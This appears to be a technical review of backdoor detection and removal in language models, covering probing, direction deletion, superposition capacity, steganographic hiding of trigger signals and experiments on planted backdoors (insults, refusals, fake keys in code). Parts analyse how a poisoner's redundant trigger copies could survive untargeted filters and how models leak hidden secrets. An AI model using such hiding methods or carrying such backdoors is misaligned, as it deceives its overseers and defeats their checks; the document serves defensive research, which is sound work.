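In a real video model, the researchers deleted ten directions that probes had used to detect whether a hand was touching an object. New probes then scored 0.665 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers stretched the coordinates before the deletions and undid the stretching afterward, new probes scored 0.776, even though the stretching lost no information.

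The count no longer depends on the coordinates if the procedure uses a measure of angle that changes with them, such as one based on the covariance of the original states. In a test with a two-dimensional concept in eight dimensions, ordinary deletion gave a count of two in the original coordinates and eight after moderate or strong stretching. The covariance version always gave two. Jin and colleagues don't regard covariance as the only correct choice, and recommend that anyone who reports a count also state the measure of angle, the type of probe, the sample and the stopping rule.

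### What a surviving signal means

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues tested whether deleting language directions makes a prompt's language unreadable from the model's activations. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters the same math problems in eleven languages and averaged the activations for each language. The differences between the eleven averages span ten directions, which they deleted from a middle layer. They then compared two probes that predicted the language, a frozen probe trained on the unedited activations and a refitted probe trained on the edited ones.

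In three models, the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 100% to between 24% and 36%. In the fourth, R1-Distill-7B, it was still 94.6%. Deleting ten random directions left it at 100% in every model. The refitted probes never scored below 99.7%, even in tests that deleted up to 100 directions. Someone who used only frozen probes could therefore wrongly conclude that the edit had removed most of the language information from three of the models.

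This is consistent with the theorem that every linear probe fails when the averages are equal. The researchers computed the averages on 7,500 competition problems, where deleting the ten directions would have made any linear probe useless. But they trained and tested the probes on 250 grade-school problems, where the deletion did not fully equalize the averages. A defender who fits a filter to one set of triggered prompts could have the same problem on another set.

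A refitted probe may succeed because the state contains a second copy of the signal. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a state (y, y), where a new probe can use whichever number the edit leaves. The probe may also succeed because the deletion was poorly aimed, as with (S + N, N), or because another property tends to occur with the signal.

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the last possibility with an imagined model that uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Even if an edit completely removed the direction for singular and plural, a probe could infer the number from the choice of verb. To make every probe fail, the edit would have to delete the verb as well. Guerner and colleagues found that a single direction was enough to control whether two real language models produced singular or plural verbs.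 The same approach did not work for grammatical gender in French.

A probe used to select what to delete can also rely on correlated properties. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even if the target property has features of its own that are enough for perfect accuracy. A probe trained to separate two classes by the widest possible margin will also use a correlated feature if that widens the margin.

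In their example, the first number in a state encodes profession, the second encodes gender, and a classifier predicts profession from the sign of the first number. The ideal gender probe would use only the second number, but a correlation in the training data tilts its direction to (1, 2)/√5. Deleting that direction turns (1, 3) into (−0.4, 0.2) and (1, −3) into (2, −1). These two people have the same profession, but the classifier now assigns them different ones because of their gender. An auditor who saw the predictions change might conclude that the classifier had already relied on gender, when the edit introduced that dependence. In experiments on four datasets, INLP removed more of the useful information as the correlation grew, and eventually reduced the classifier to chance accuracy.

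### Decodable versus causal

Even a perfect probe would not show whether a model uses what the probe detects. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe on BERT's states could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Deleting the 36 directions that INLP found for phrase starts barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting the directions for coarse parts of speech lowered it to 61.9%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy for a property did not predict how much BERT relied on it.

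Elazar and colleagues compared each deletion with deleting the same number of random directions, because any large deletion can do damage. This comparison changed the conclusion when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment. Deleting the 779 directions INLP found for grammatical relations reduced BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%, but deleting 779 random directions reduced it to 4.7%, so we can't tell from this result whether BERT uses grammatical relations. Deleting 41 directions based on class averages lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while deleting 41 random ones left it at 94.0%, which is much better evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

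Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested which parts of a probe's direction affected a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used an existing type of probe that detects whether a statement is true. They split the probe's direction using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Of the 100 dictionary directions that best matched the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

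Deleting 16 directions that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 changed 27%. Deleting directions that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. Yet the probe-only directions shifted the probe's reading almost five times as much as the shared ones. In a test on 800 statements, deleting 16 shared directions turned 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way, but did not make the model more accurate.

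Jiang tested small networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After he deleted a single probe direction, a refitted probe recovered the original accuracy in nearly every case. In a transformer trained on brackets, the deletion reduced the model's task accuracy by almost a third, although a refitted probe still decoded the nesting depth perfectly. The model therefore depended on the deleted direction even though its state still encoded the depth without it.

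Jiang then ran INLP until probes failed and deleted all the directions it had found. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while random deletions of equal rank reduced it by less than 3%. This is evidence that the models used signals beyond the first probe's direction, and it is better evidence than a count. It doesn't show that they needed so many directions, because deleting fewer, better-chosen directions might have had the same effect. In one pretrained model, deleting the first direction had almost no effect, but that direction carried no more variance than a random one, so the first probe may have found the wrong direction.

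### A check an auditor can run

An auditor who knows a trigger can avoid most of these problems by testing the behavior directly. The procedure requires access to the model's activations and enough prompts to set some aside for testing.

1. **Prepare matched prompts.** Run identical prompts with and without the trigger, so that the type of text does not reveal which ones contain it. Record the attack success rate (ASR) and the prediction loss on ordinary text.
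2. **Sweep the removed rank.** Start with the difference-in-means direction, then delete more directions, such as the shifts measured in separate contexts or the leading directions of the covariance difference.
3. **Measure behavior at every rank.** Use the prompts set aside for testing. Check that triggered prompts now get normal responses and not merely different ones, and that the loss on ordinary text has not risen much.
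4. **Refit the probes.** Train new ones on the edited states and test them on other prompts. Include a small neural network, because a linear probe can miss a nonlinear code.
5. **Delete random subspaces of the same rank.** Use many random draws. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, found that results varied so much between draws that a single one could make an important feature look irrelevant.
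6. **Repeat by context, layer and position.** Fit and test the edit separately for each kind of text, at several depths, and at the trigger, the final token and all positions together.

The results of steps 3 to 5 have to be read together:

| ASR after the edit | Refitted probes | ASR after random deletions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls at low rank | Near chance | Stays high | The signal at this point in the network fits within the deleted directions |
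| Falls at low rank | Still succeed | Stays high | The behavior needed the deleted directions, and what remains is decodable but not enough to set it off |
| Stays high | Still succeed | Stays high | The edit missed a signal that the model may be using, because of another copy or poor aim |
| Stays high | Near chance | Stays high | The signal has a form these probes cannot read, or reaches the output by another route |
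| Falls only at high rank | Either | Also falls | The edit is damaging the model in general |

When a behavior survives an edit, the signal may have another copy, or the edit may have targeted the wrong directions. To tell which, the auditor can estimate the directions again from new prompts. If a different edit of the same rank stops the behavior, the first edit targeted the wrong directions. If only higher-rank edits stop it, the signal probably occupies more directions. The lowest successful rank is still only an upper limit on the number of directions required, because an untried edit of lower rank might also work.

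The answer can also depend on whether a researcher deletes directions or adds them. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) identifies five candidate directions for refusal. Deletion suppressed refusals much less effectively when the researchers left out the first direction. When they pushed Qwen3-8B along single directions to make it refuse harmless requests, the second caused some refusals but soon produced garbage, the third and fourth had little effect, and the fifth had none. The paper does not establish whether this difference comes from the model or from a mistake in the implementation.

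Repeating the test separately in each context can reveal a signal that changes direction. If one deletion stops the behavior in recipes and another stops it in contracts, but neither works for both, the trigger uses different directions in different contexts. Token positions need a separate test, because a copy of the signal at another token can look like an extra direction. If an edit at the final token fails but the same edit at every token of that layer succeeds, the signal was reaching the output from earlier tokens, and a higher-rank edit at the final token might not have stopped it.

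## How much room does the residual stream have for extra copies?

A residual stream of width 4,096 has room for tens of thousands of nearly perpendicular directions, so a model would not run out of space for extra copies of a trigger signal. But the network also has to write each copy, keep it from interfering with other signals and read it back, and these steps can use up capacity much faster than storage does.

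### Superposition

In d dimensions, at most d directions can be at right angles to one another. A network can represent more than d features if it lets their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. A feature is any property of the input that the network tracks, such as being in French or containing a trigger. Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in 2022 in toy models that compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. When each feature was rarely active, the trained models represented more features than they had numbers to store them in.

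Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the research since then, give a very small example. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share one stored number:

h = f₁ − f₂

A positive h means that the first feature is on, and a negative h means that the second is. The code fails only when both are on, because h is then 0, just as it is when both are off. If each feature is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the other, the code fails on one input in 10,000. A network that stored only the first feature and always output "off" for the second would be wrong on one input in 100. But only a nonlinear reader can benefit, because the best linear reader explains only half of the variance in each feature, however rare the features are.

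Overlapping directions can also cancel. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, work well for three features if only one is on at a time. If all three are on equally, they add up to zero, which is indistinguishable from all three being off.

### Counting nearly perpendicular directions

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. Their cosine is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.016 for d = 4,096. Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, give a bound on the probability of a larger overlap:

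P(|cosine| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2)

N random directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by ε or more is below N² exp(−dε²/2). This is less than one as long as N is at most

exp(dε²/4)

For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 10.24 and the limit is about 28,000 directions. With half that many directions, the expected number of bad pairs is below 1/4, so a random draw has at least a 75% chance of containing none.

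The result depends steeply on both d and ε:

| Largest cosine allowed | Directions at d = 768 | Directions at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 28,000 |
| 0.2 | 2,200 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |

The formula's count is too low in the smallest entries, since the d coordinate axes are already perpendicular. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) estimates that roughly 1,000 to 100,000 vectors are achievable in practice at d = 768, the width of GPT-2, when the largest cosine between any two is 0.1.

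Arranging directions carefully can't make their average overlap much lower than that of random directions. For 28,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine is 0.0156, and according to a bound that Shi and colleagues review, no arrangement can bring it below 0.0144.

*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out that nearly perpendicular directions don't add dimensions. All 28,000 directions lie in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so most are linear combinations of the others. The rank of S, the matrix of shifts that a trigger causes, therefore can't exceed 4,096, however many copies there are.

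### What an untargeted filter removes

Suppose a defender who knows nothing about the trigger deletes k random perpendicular directions from a d-dimensional residual stream. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) explains that these directions contain, on average, k/d of a signal's squared length. If the signal has length one, the squares of its components along d perpendicular axes add up to one. When the axes are randomly oriented, each square has the same average, 1/d, so k of them add up to k/d on average.

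When the filter removes k = 10 of the d = 4,096 directions, a reader aligned with the signal still receives 99.76% of the signal's original value. To halve that value, the defender would have to delete 2,048 directions, half of the residual stream.

A signal therefore doesn't need extra copies to survive an untargeted low-rank filter. Redundancy could matter only if the defender aims the filter at the signal.

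A bottleneck that kept r random dimensions out of d would keep r/d of each signal's squared length. For the smallest and largest r that Hernandez tested in GPT-2, 100 and 700, this would be 13% and 91%. His bottlenecks were trained, though, so the dimensions they kept were not random.

### Interference between active features

A linear reader for one feature also picks up every other active feature, in proportion to how much their directions overlap. If cosines can be as large as 0.1, five other features of strength 1 could together add 0.5 to a reading, which is halfway between "off" and "on". To guarantee a small total error with s features active, each cosine must be smaller than a fixed tolerance divided by s. In the formula above, dividing ε by s means multiplying d by s².

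Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that linear readers need a width that grows almost with the square of the number of active features, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. More elaborate nonlinear readers need a width that grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features. Adding a threshold to each linear reader does not help much.

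These guarantees cover the worst case. Usually some overlaps are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, put the typical interference at about √(s/d), which is 0.06 for s = 16 active features and d = 4,096. They also calculate the width at which one layer of threshold units can compute, for every pair of features, whether both are on. With 16 of 28,000 features active, their formulas give a width of about 2,100 to 3,300, depending on how strictly errors are counted and whether the thresholds are tuned.

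If a trigger adds ten copies of its signal, each as strong as an ordinary feature, there are 26 active features and the required width rises to between 3,900 and 5,600, which may be more than the model has. This estimate is rough because the formulas are exact only for very large networks with random directions, and few models would need to get all 392 million pairs right.

The model could make the copies weaker instead. A hundred copies of strength 0.1 have the same total squared length as one copy of strength 1. But each copy would be barely stronger than the typical interference, so a component reading them would have to add up many of them, and it would fail if a filter removed most of them.

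Copies that use a different direction in each context would interfere less, because only one is active at a time. A rank-1 filter also can't delete them all. However, the network has to detect a combination, such as "trigger and recipe" or "trigger and contract", before it can write the right copy, so it has to compute new features as well as store them.

### Storing features and computing them

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that representing features can take far fewer neurons than computing them. Representing m features can take as few as order log m neurons if only a few are active at once. Computing m features takes at least order √(m log m) neurons in the cases the paper studies. These include a list of "and" combinations like those above and simply moving m features to new places, so even copying features takes neurons.

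Adler and Shavit derive their lower bound by counting. Suppose an architecture's weights can be set to produce m given combinations in any order. There are m! orders (m × (m − 1) × … × 1), so specifying one takes about m log m bits. A network with n neurons in each of a few layers has on the order of n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n² must be at least on the order of m log m, so the network can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit.

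The bound omits constant factors, so it gives no exact number for a real model. If those factors were one, 4,096 neurons could compute about 2 million features. That is more than the 28,000 directions with cosines below 0.1 but far fewer than the 6 × 10¹⁷ with cosines below 0.2. Which limit applies first depends on how much the directions can overlap before the components that read them become too inaccurate.

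A hundred context-specific copies of one trigger signal would be a tiny part of 2 million. The bound would make it very hard to keep a hundred copies of every feature, but it doesn't rule out a few spare copies for one backdoor. It also applies only to architectures that can be set to any task in a large family, and a network built for one task may need much less.

Models may even compute some combinations of features without being trained to. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) connect each neuron to a random subset of features and make it fire when at least two of them are on. Averaging the neurons connected to both features in a pair shows whether both are on. This works for all pairs at once with far fewer neurons than pairs. They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every pair readable. A probe could therefore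 detect "trigger and recipe" in a model that never uses that combination.

### Error correction between layers

Overlap leaves a small error in every feature that a layer computes, and the next layer builds on the result. Over many layers, the errors can grow exponentially. To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues insert an error-correcting layer after each computing layer. The correcting layer links each feature to a small random set of neurons, with a random plus or minus sign on each link, and performs three operations:

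1. Read the strength of each feature from the incoming state.
2. Add that strength, with the sign of the link, to every neuron linked to the feature.
3. Round each neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.

With d = 4,096 and up to 16 active features, each feature would be linked to about 16 neurons. If there were 28,000 features, each neuron would be linked to about 109 of them. If each feature's reading is off by 0.02 in a random direction, the neuron is typically off by 0.02 × √109, or 0.21, and rounding removes the error completely because it is below 1/3. If the readings are off by 0.04, the typical error is 0.42 and the correction often fails. It can also fail when three or more active features share a neuron, because their sum may fall outside the range from −2 to 2.

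A network that worked this way would repair the damage from an untargeted filter. Deleting 400 random directions lowers a reading from 1 to about 0.9, which the correcting layer would round back to 1 and write out at full strength. If there were no other errors, the defender would have to delete more than 1,365 dimensions, a third of the total, before the repair became incomplete. But error correction can also help a well-aimed filter. Once the filter pushes the reading below 1/3, the correcting layer rounds it to 0, removing what the filter left behind.

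Error correction has three costs in this construction:

- **Depth.** The network needs twice as many layers.
- **Number of features.** A network of width d can handle only about d^1.5 features per layer, or 262,000 for d = 4,096, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) explains where this limit comes from. Overlap causes unavoidable errors of about d^(−1/2), and the correcting layer can tolerate errors of only about d^(1/4)/m^(1/2). The two are equal when m = d^1.5.
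- **Active features.** The required width grows with s², so going from 16 to 26 active features multiplies it by about 2.6.

Adler and Shavit avoid the d^1.5 limit with a design in which each computing stage produces exact outputs, so no errors accumulate.

### The price of a wider filter

A defender who isn't sure where the signal is might delete many more directions. With k = 400 and d = 4,096, the filter is more likely to remove the directions that matter, but unrelated features lose about 9.8% of their squared length on average, or 5% of their length. If the defender picks the 400 directions at random, the trigger signal also loses about 9.8%, no more than any other feature. If the defender instead deletes shifts measured in 400 different contexts, the filter removes those shifts completely, while unrelated features lose the same amount on average as before.

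The remaining features also have less room, since they now share 3,696 dimensions. The guaranteed number of directions with cosines below 0.1 falls from 28,000 to 10,300. But the typical cosine rises only from 0.0156 to 0.0164, which would barely affect most components that read from the residual stream.

Filtering at every layer can remove much more of a feature than filtering once. Suppose a defender deletes a different random set of 400 directions at each of 32 layers. If only an early layer writes a feature, the feature would keep 0.902³², or 3.7%, of its squared length. It would keep 90.2% if the defender deleted the same 400 directions every time.

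These losses are averages, and a feature that lies mostly in the deleted directions loses far more. Wang destroyed most of Pythia-6.9B's in-context copying by deleting 0.05% of the dimensions at every layer. Random deletions fit the k/d rule better. When Belrose and colleagues deleted random directions from LLaMA-7B, its prediction loss did not change.

### Evidence from trained networks

The k/d rule provably holds for any signal if the deleted directions are random. The bounds on reading and computing features are theorems about idealized networks, in which only a few features are active at once and, in most cases, each is either on or off. Shi and colleagues note that the published argument for deep networks with error correction is only a proof sketch. None of these results shows that training produces such a network.

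The directions in trained models are not random. Luisto found that the vectors representing GPT-2's tokens before the first layer have an average pairwise cosine of 0.27. Cosines between random vectors of that width would average zero, with a typical size of 0.04. The token vectors are probably mixtures of many features, so this average doesn't show how much the features overlap.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how many features a layer holds. They train a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations and calculate how evenly the autoencoder uses the directions in its dictionary. In Pythia-70M, the estimate peaks in the early MLP layers and then declines. They also found that networks hold fewer features when trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons. This fits the idea that dropout makes a network store each feature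 more redundantly, but the estimate doesn't measure redundancy directly.

Evidence for error correction is weaker. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small in which slightly changing the activations barely affected the output. The theory predicts this behavior, so they regard it as weak evidence that the model corrects errors.

Shi and colleagues describe a more direct test by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained a network with 50 neurons to compute a simple nonlinear function of 100 separate features. With squared error as the loss, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it handled all 100 with some loss of accuracy. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. When they moved one feature's activation pattern to the neurons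 of another, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. Training can therefore produce a shared code somewhat like the one in the theory, depending on the loss function. Each feature still has only one main direction, though, which a rank-1 filter could delete.

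## What do steganography capacity results say about hiding a behavior?

Steganography means hiding information in an ordinary-looking carrier, such as a photograph, to avoid suspicion. A carrier's capacity is how much it can hold under some limit on damage or detectability. Researchers have measured capacities of many megabytes in neural network weights. A backdoor can't use most of that space, though its trigger signal needs only one bit per prompt to mark the trigger as present or absent. The theorems about hiding from an inspector also assume conditions that activations don't satisfy.

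### Spare bits in the weights

Networks used to store each weight as a 32-bit number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the order of magnitude and 23 for the digits. Most networks need less precision. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained three networks to sort malware into ten families, then overwrote the lowest-order bits of the weights with text from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, one more bit at a time. The transformer lost no accuracy when 24 of the 32 bits were overwritten, but it lost a great deal when 25 were.

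The reported capacity of 3.92 GB for this transformer should be in gigabits. The network has about 175.7 million weights, and 24 bits in each come to about 0.53 GB. The entire model takes up only 0.70 GB.

Agrawal, Jou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models*, extended the experiment to ten kinds of model. They could overwrite between 19 and 27 bits per weight before accuracy fell by about 1%. Overwriting 19 bits changes a weight by at most about 6%. The 27 bits came from a support vector machine, a much simpler kind of classifier. Capacity also varied within the image classifier InceptionV3, where the layers retrained on malware had 25 spare bits per weight but the frozen layers had only 14.

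Mei and Stamp (2025), in *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, made similar measurements on nine image classifiers, using photographs instead of malware. They could set 18 to 24 bits per weight to zero while losing about 1% in accuracy. InceptionV3 had 20 spare bits in this test, so the count seems to depend on the task or the method as well as on the weights. They treated the spare bits as a chance to compress the models and save energy.

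Language model developers have already made much of that saving by commonly storing weights in 16 bits or fewer. One 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps the first half of the 32-bit number and drops the rest. A network with 18 to 24 spare bits out of 32 would have only 2 to 8 left in bfloat16. Wood and Stringer (2026) note in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* that 8-bit and even 6-bit versions of language models are widely considered nearly equivalent to the originals. By that standard, 16-bit weights still have some room for hidden data, but 6-bit weights have little.

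Wood and Stringer also studied storing a message in the order of a network's internal units, which doesn't rely on spare precision. The units can be arranged in many different orders without changing what the network computes. In Mistral 7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, the order can hold 714 KB, or roughly 0.005% of the model's size at 16 bits. When they used all of this capacity, the model's top-ranked next token stayed the same at 98.7% of positions.

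### Storage without function

All of this space is spare because the network's output barely depends on it, so data stored there can't make a model switch languages when a trigger appears in its input. Wood and Stringer's payload does nothing until a separate program reads it from the weights.

Hidden files and backdoors also call for different defenses. A defender can remove a hidden file by randomizing the lowest-order bits of the weights, or by putting the units in a new random order, which destroyed the payload in all of Wood and Stringer's tests. Neither step should stop a backdoor. A reordered network computes the same function, apart from rounding, so it still responds to the trigger. The shift that the trigger causes in the activations moves to different coordinates but keeps its length and rank. An activation filter might disable a backdoor, but it would not remove a file hidden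 in the weights.

A backdoor depends on the network using a signal in its activations, and if that signal is strong enough to change the output, a defender can in principle detect it. Steganography theory shows how strong the signal must be.

### What an inspector can tell

The theory usually starts with two prisoners, Alice and Bob, whose messages pass through a warden. Alice wants to send Bob an escape plan inside an innocent-looking message, and the warden will act if she suspects anything. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measured Alice's security by comparing two probability distributions: P_C for innocent messages and P_S for messages that hide something. The measure is the relative entropy

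D = Σ P_C(x) log₂(P_C(x) / P_S(x))

where the sum runs over all possible messages x. If the two distributions are identical, D is zero and the warden can only guess. Cachin proved that a warden who never makes a false accusation must miss a hidden message with a probability of at least 2^(−D). This is 93% for D = 0.1 and 3% for D = 5.

In a backdoored model, the "message" is the set of activations at all positions of some layer. P_C is its distribution for ordinary prompts, and P_S is its distribution for prompts with the trigger. The later layers correspond to Bob, but the warden's bound also applies to them, because a network that responds only to the trigger distinguishes the two kinds of activations. The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model failed to respond to its French trigger 1.1% of the time. If it never switched to French without the trigger, D must be at least log₂(1/0.011), or about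 6.5 bits. So if a backdoor is reliable, triggered activations can't be statistically similar to ordinary ones. The bound guarantees that a good test exists, but not that the test is linear or easy to find.

In Cachin's setup, Alice and Bob avoid this problem by sharing a secret key that lets Bob read messages that look innocent to the warden. A downloaded model's layers have no such secret, because the defender has the weights, which contain everything the later layers use to decode the signal. The attacker's remaining secret is the trigger. Three words from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10¹⁵ sequences, far too many to try one by one. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has samples from P_C but none from P_S, so they can't compare the two distributions, however large D is.

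Experiments on models that hide secrets in their own text also show that detection depends heavily on what the inspector can observe. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) proves that a model's output can carry large payloads while the usual statistics of the text stay within the range that ordinary fine-tuning produces. But linear probes on the final layers recovered the secrets much more accurately from the malicious models than from the original models.

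*Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) trained five models of 8 to 14 billion parameters to leak 32-bit secrets. In the first stage, the researchers tested each model with a linear probe and a small neural network. Together the two detectors flagged all five models, though each missed a model that the other caught. In both papers, the researchers knew the secrets and could train probes to look for them. A defender who had only the text, or who didn't know what to look for, would have a harder task.

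### The square root law

The amount a sender can safely hide grows in proportion to the carrier's size if the sender knows the distribution of innocent messages exactly and can imitate it. Otherwise, it grows only in proportion to the square root of the carrier's size, as Ker (2010) explains in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*.

Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, gives a short proof for a carrier of n independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability p. Alice replaces a share β of them with message bits, which are 1 with a different probability q. For small β, the relative entropy in natural units is about

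nβ²(p − q)² / (2p(1 − p))

To keep this from growing with n, Alice must shrink β in proportion to 1/√n. The number of bits she replaces, nβ, then grows only as √n.

The warden can catch Alice by counting ones. Suppose p is 0.4 and q is 0.5. In a carrier of 10,000 bits, replacing 1,000 raises the expected number of ones by 100, while the count typically varies by about 49 by chance. In a carrier of a million bits, replacing the same 10% raises the expected number by 10,000, while chance variation is only about 490. To be as safe as before, Alice can replace only 10,000 bits, which is 10 times as many in a carrier 100 times as large.

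Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, proved the law for carriers in which each element depends on the one before. The law also fits real images fairly well. Filler reproduces an experiment on JPEG files in which the payload at a fixed rate of detection errors grew as image size to the power of 0.53 or 0.54.

A state with 4,096 coordinates has a square root of 64. If the law applied and its constant factor were about one, a single state could hide dozens of bits, far more than a one-bit flag requires. But the theory differs from the situation in a language model in several ways:

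| Assumption behind the law | Activations in a poisoned model |
|---|---|
| The carrier comes from a source outside the hider's control | The poisoner's training shapes ordinary activations as well as triggered ones |
| Elements are independent, or each depends on the one before | Coordinates have no natural order, and any of them may be correlated |
| The hider alters elements independently of one another | A trigger can shift many coordinates in fixed proportions |
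| Sender and receiver share a secret key at least proportional to the message | The defender has all the weights, including those that read the signal |
| The message grows with the carrier | The message is one bit at any width |

The poisoner's control over the carrier makes hiding easier. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) cites a proof that a hider who can write the carrier can embed an amount proportional to n instead of √n. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warns against treating the square root law as universal, because several models of steganography allow linear growth. The missing key makes hiding harder, at least from a defender who can produce triggered activations. So the law isn't a reliable upper or lower limit on how much the poisoner can hide.

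### A hider against an attacker

Cachin's warden only watches, whereas a filter changes the carrier. O'Sullivan and Moulin (2003), in *Information-theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding*, analyzed this harder case as a game. The hider embeds a message in some host data and may distort the data only up to a fixed limit. An attacker then distorts the result, up to a limit of its own, to destroy the message. The hiding capacity is the highest rate at which the message can still get through reliably when both sides play as well as possible. (In this game the "attacker" has the defender's role, because it tries to remove what someone else hid.)

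*Information theoretic analysis of steganography* (O'Sullivan, Moulin and Ettinger, 1998), an earlier version of the analysis, showed that the best attack corresponds to data compression. A compressor keeps what it needs to reproduce the host and discards the rest, including any hidden message that doesn't help reproduce the host. A bottleneck filter trained on clean text does much the same to activations.

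Shannon's formula for a signal in Gaussian noise gives a rough idea of how much can survive an attacker who knows nothing about where the message is. Each number can carry

½ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

bits. Suppose the attacker adds noise with 100 times the power of the hidden signal. Each number then carries only 0.0072 bits, but 4,096 of them carry 29 bits in total, which is still much more than one. This assumes an ideal decoder and counts only the attacker's noise, while a real reader would also have to cope with interference from other features. More noise would eventually work. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) shows that a strong enough attack drives the capacity of its channel to zero. In a language model, though, that much noise could also destroy the information the model needs for ordinary text.

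The game usually limits each side by the total size of its changes. This limit suits activations badly, because the size of a change inside a language model doesn't reliably predict how much harm it does. Deleting two well-chosen dimensions, for example, destroyed most of Pythia-6.9B's in-context copying. A defender who knows the trigger's direction can likewise erase the signal with a very small change.

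### Three copies of one bit

A simple example shows how much this knowledge is worth. Suppose the trigger raises three of a state's 4,096 coordinates by the same amount, and a later part of the network responds if at least one of the three is still raised. A defender who doesn't know the trigger deletes 410 coordinates at random, a tenth of the total. The probability that all three copies disappear is

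(410 × 409 × 408) / (4,096 × 4,095 × 4,094) ≈ 0.001

With a single copy, the chance of deleting the flag would be about 0.1, so storing three copies makes the flag 100 times less likely to disappear. Even if the network needed at least two of the three copies, the filter would stop the behavior only about 3% of the time. The defender would have to delete about 3,250 coordinates, or 79% of the state, to have an even chance of deleting all three copies, and that would presumably wreck the model.

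A defender with triggered examples can instead delete the difference-in-means direction, which removes all three copies at once because they keep fixed proportions.

Repetition helps against the uninformed defender only because that defender's filter deletes whole coordinates. If the filter deleted 410 randomly oriented directions instead, even a single copy would keep about 90% of its strength, by the k/d rule.

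Even the pessimistic capacity estimates above leave room for dozens of bits, which is more than a one-bit flag needs. The outcome depends instead on what the defender knows, which in this example determines whether they delete one dimension or thousands.

Knowing the trigger may not be enough if the defender has few examples. Suppose the trigger raises each of the three coordinates by 3 on average, and its effect on every coordinate varies randomly by about 1 between prompts. With 100 matched prompt pairs, the random error in each coordinate's average is only 0.1. But the errors add up over 4,096 coordinates, so a filter that removes the measured direction would leave about 60% of the signal's squared length. With 10,000 pairs, it would leave 1.5%. A defender who suspected that the flag used only a few coordinates could do much better with just 100 pairs by keeping the three large differences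 and setting the other 4,093 to zero.

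## Do trained backdoors occupy one direction or many?

A defender who knows the trigger can often stop a language model's backdoor by deleting one well-estimated direction per layer. Most of the experiments that seem to point to many directions tested something else, such as whether a direction taken from one backdoor also works on another. Nobody trained these backdoors to be redundant, so the results describe what ordinary training produces and don't show what an attacker could achieve.

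### Deleting one direction per layer

Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test with NEEDLE, which edits a model's weights to remove a backdoor direction. They planted six backdoors in each of two models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The hidden behaviors were replying "You are stupid!", refusing an ordinary request, and inserting a fake secret key into code. Each behavior had two versions, one triggered by the nonsense word "BadMagic" and one by a statement of the current year.

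For each backdoor, they ran 100 prompts with and without the trigger and averaged the activations over all the tokens of the responses. The difference gave one direction per layer, and they edited layers 12 to 34. On Gemma, the edit lowered the mean ASR from 99.50% to 1.67%. On Qwen, the mean went from 99.08% to 5.00%. The table lists the ASR after the edit for each backdoor, on 200 triggered prompts:

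| Hidden behavior | Trigger | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Nonsense word | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Insult | Year | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Refusal | Nonsense word | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| Refusal | Year | 6.5% | 15.5% |
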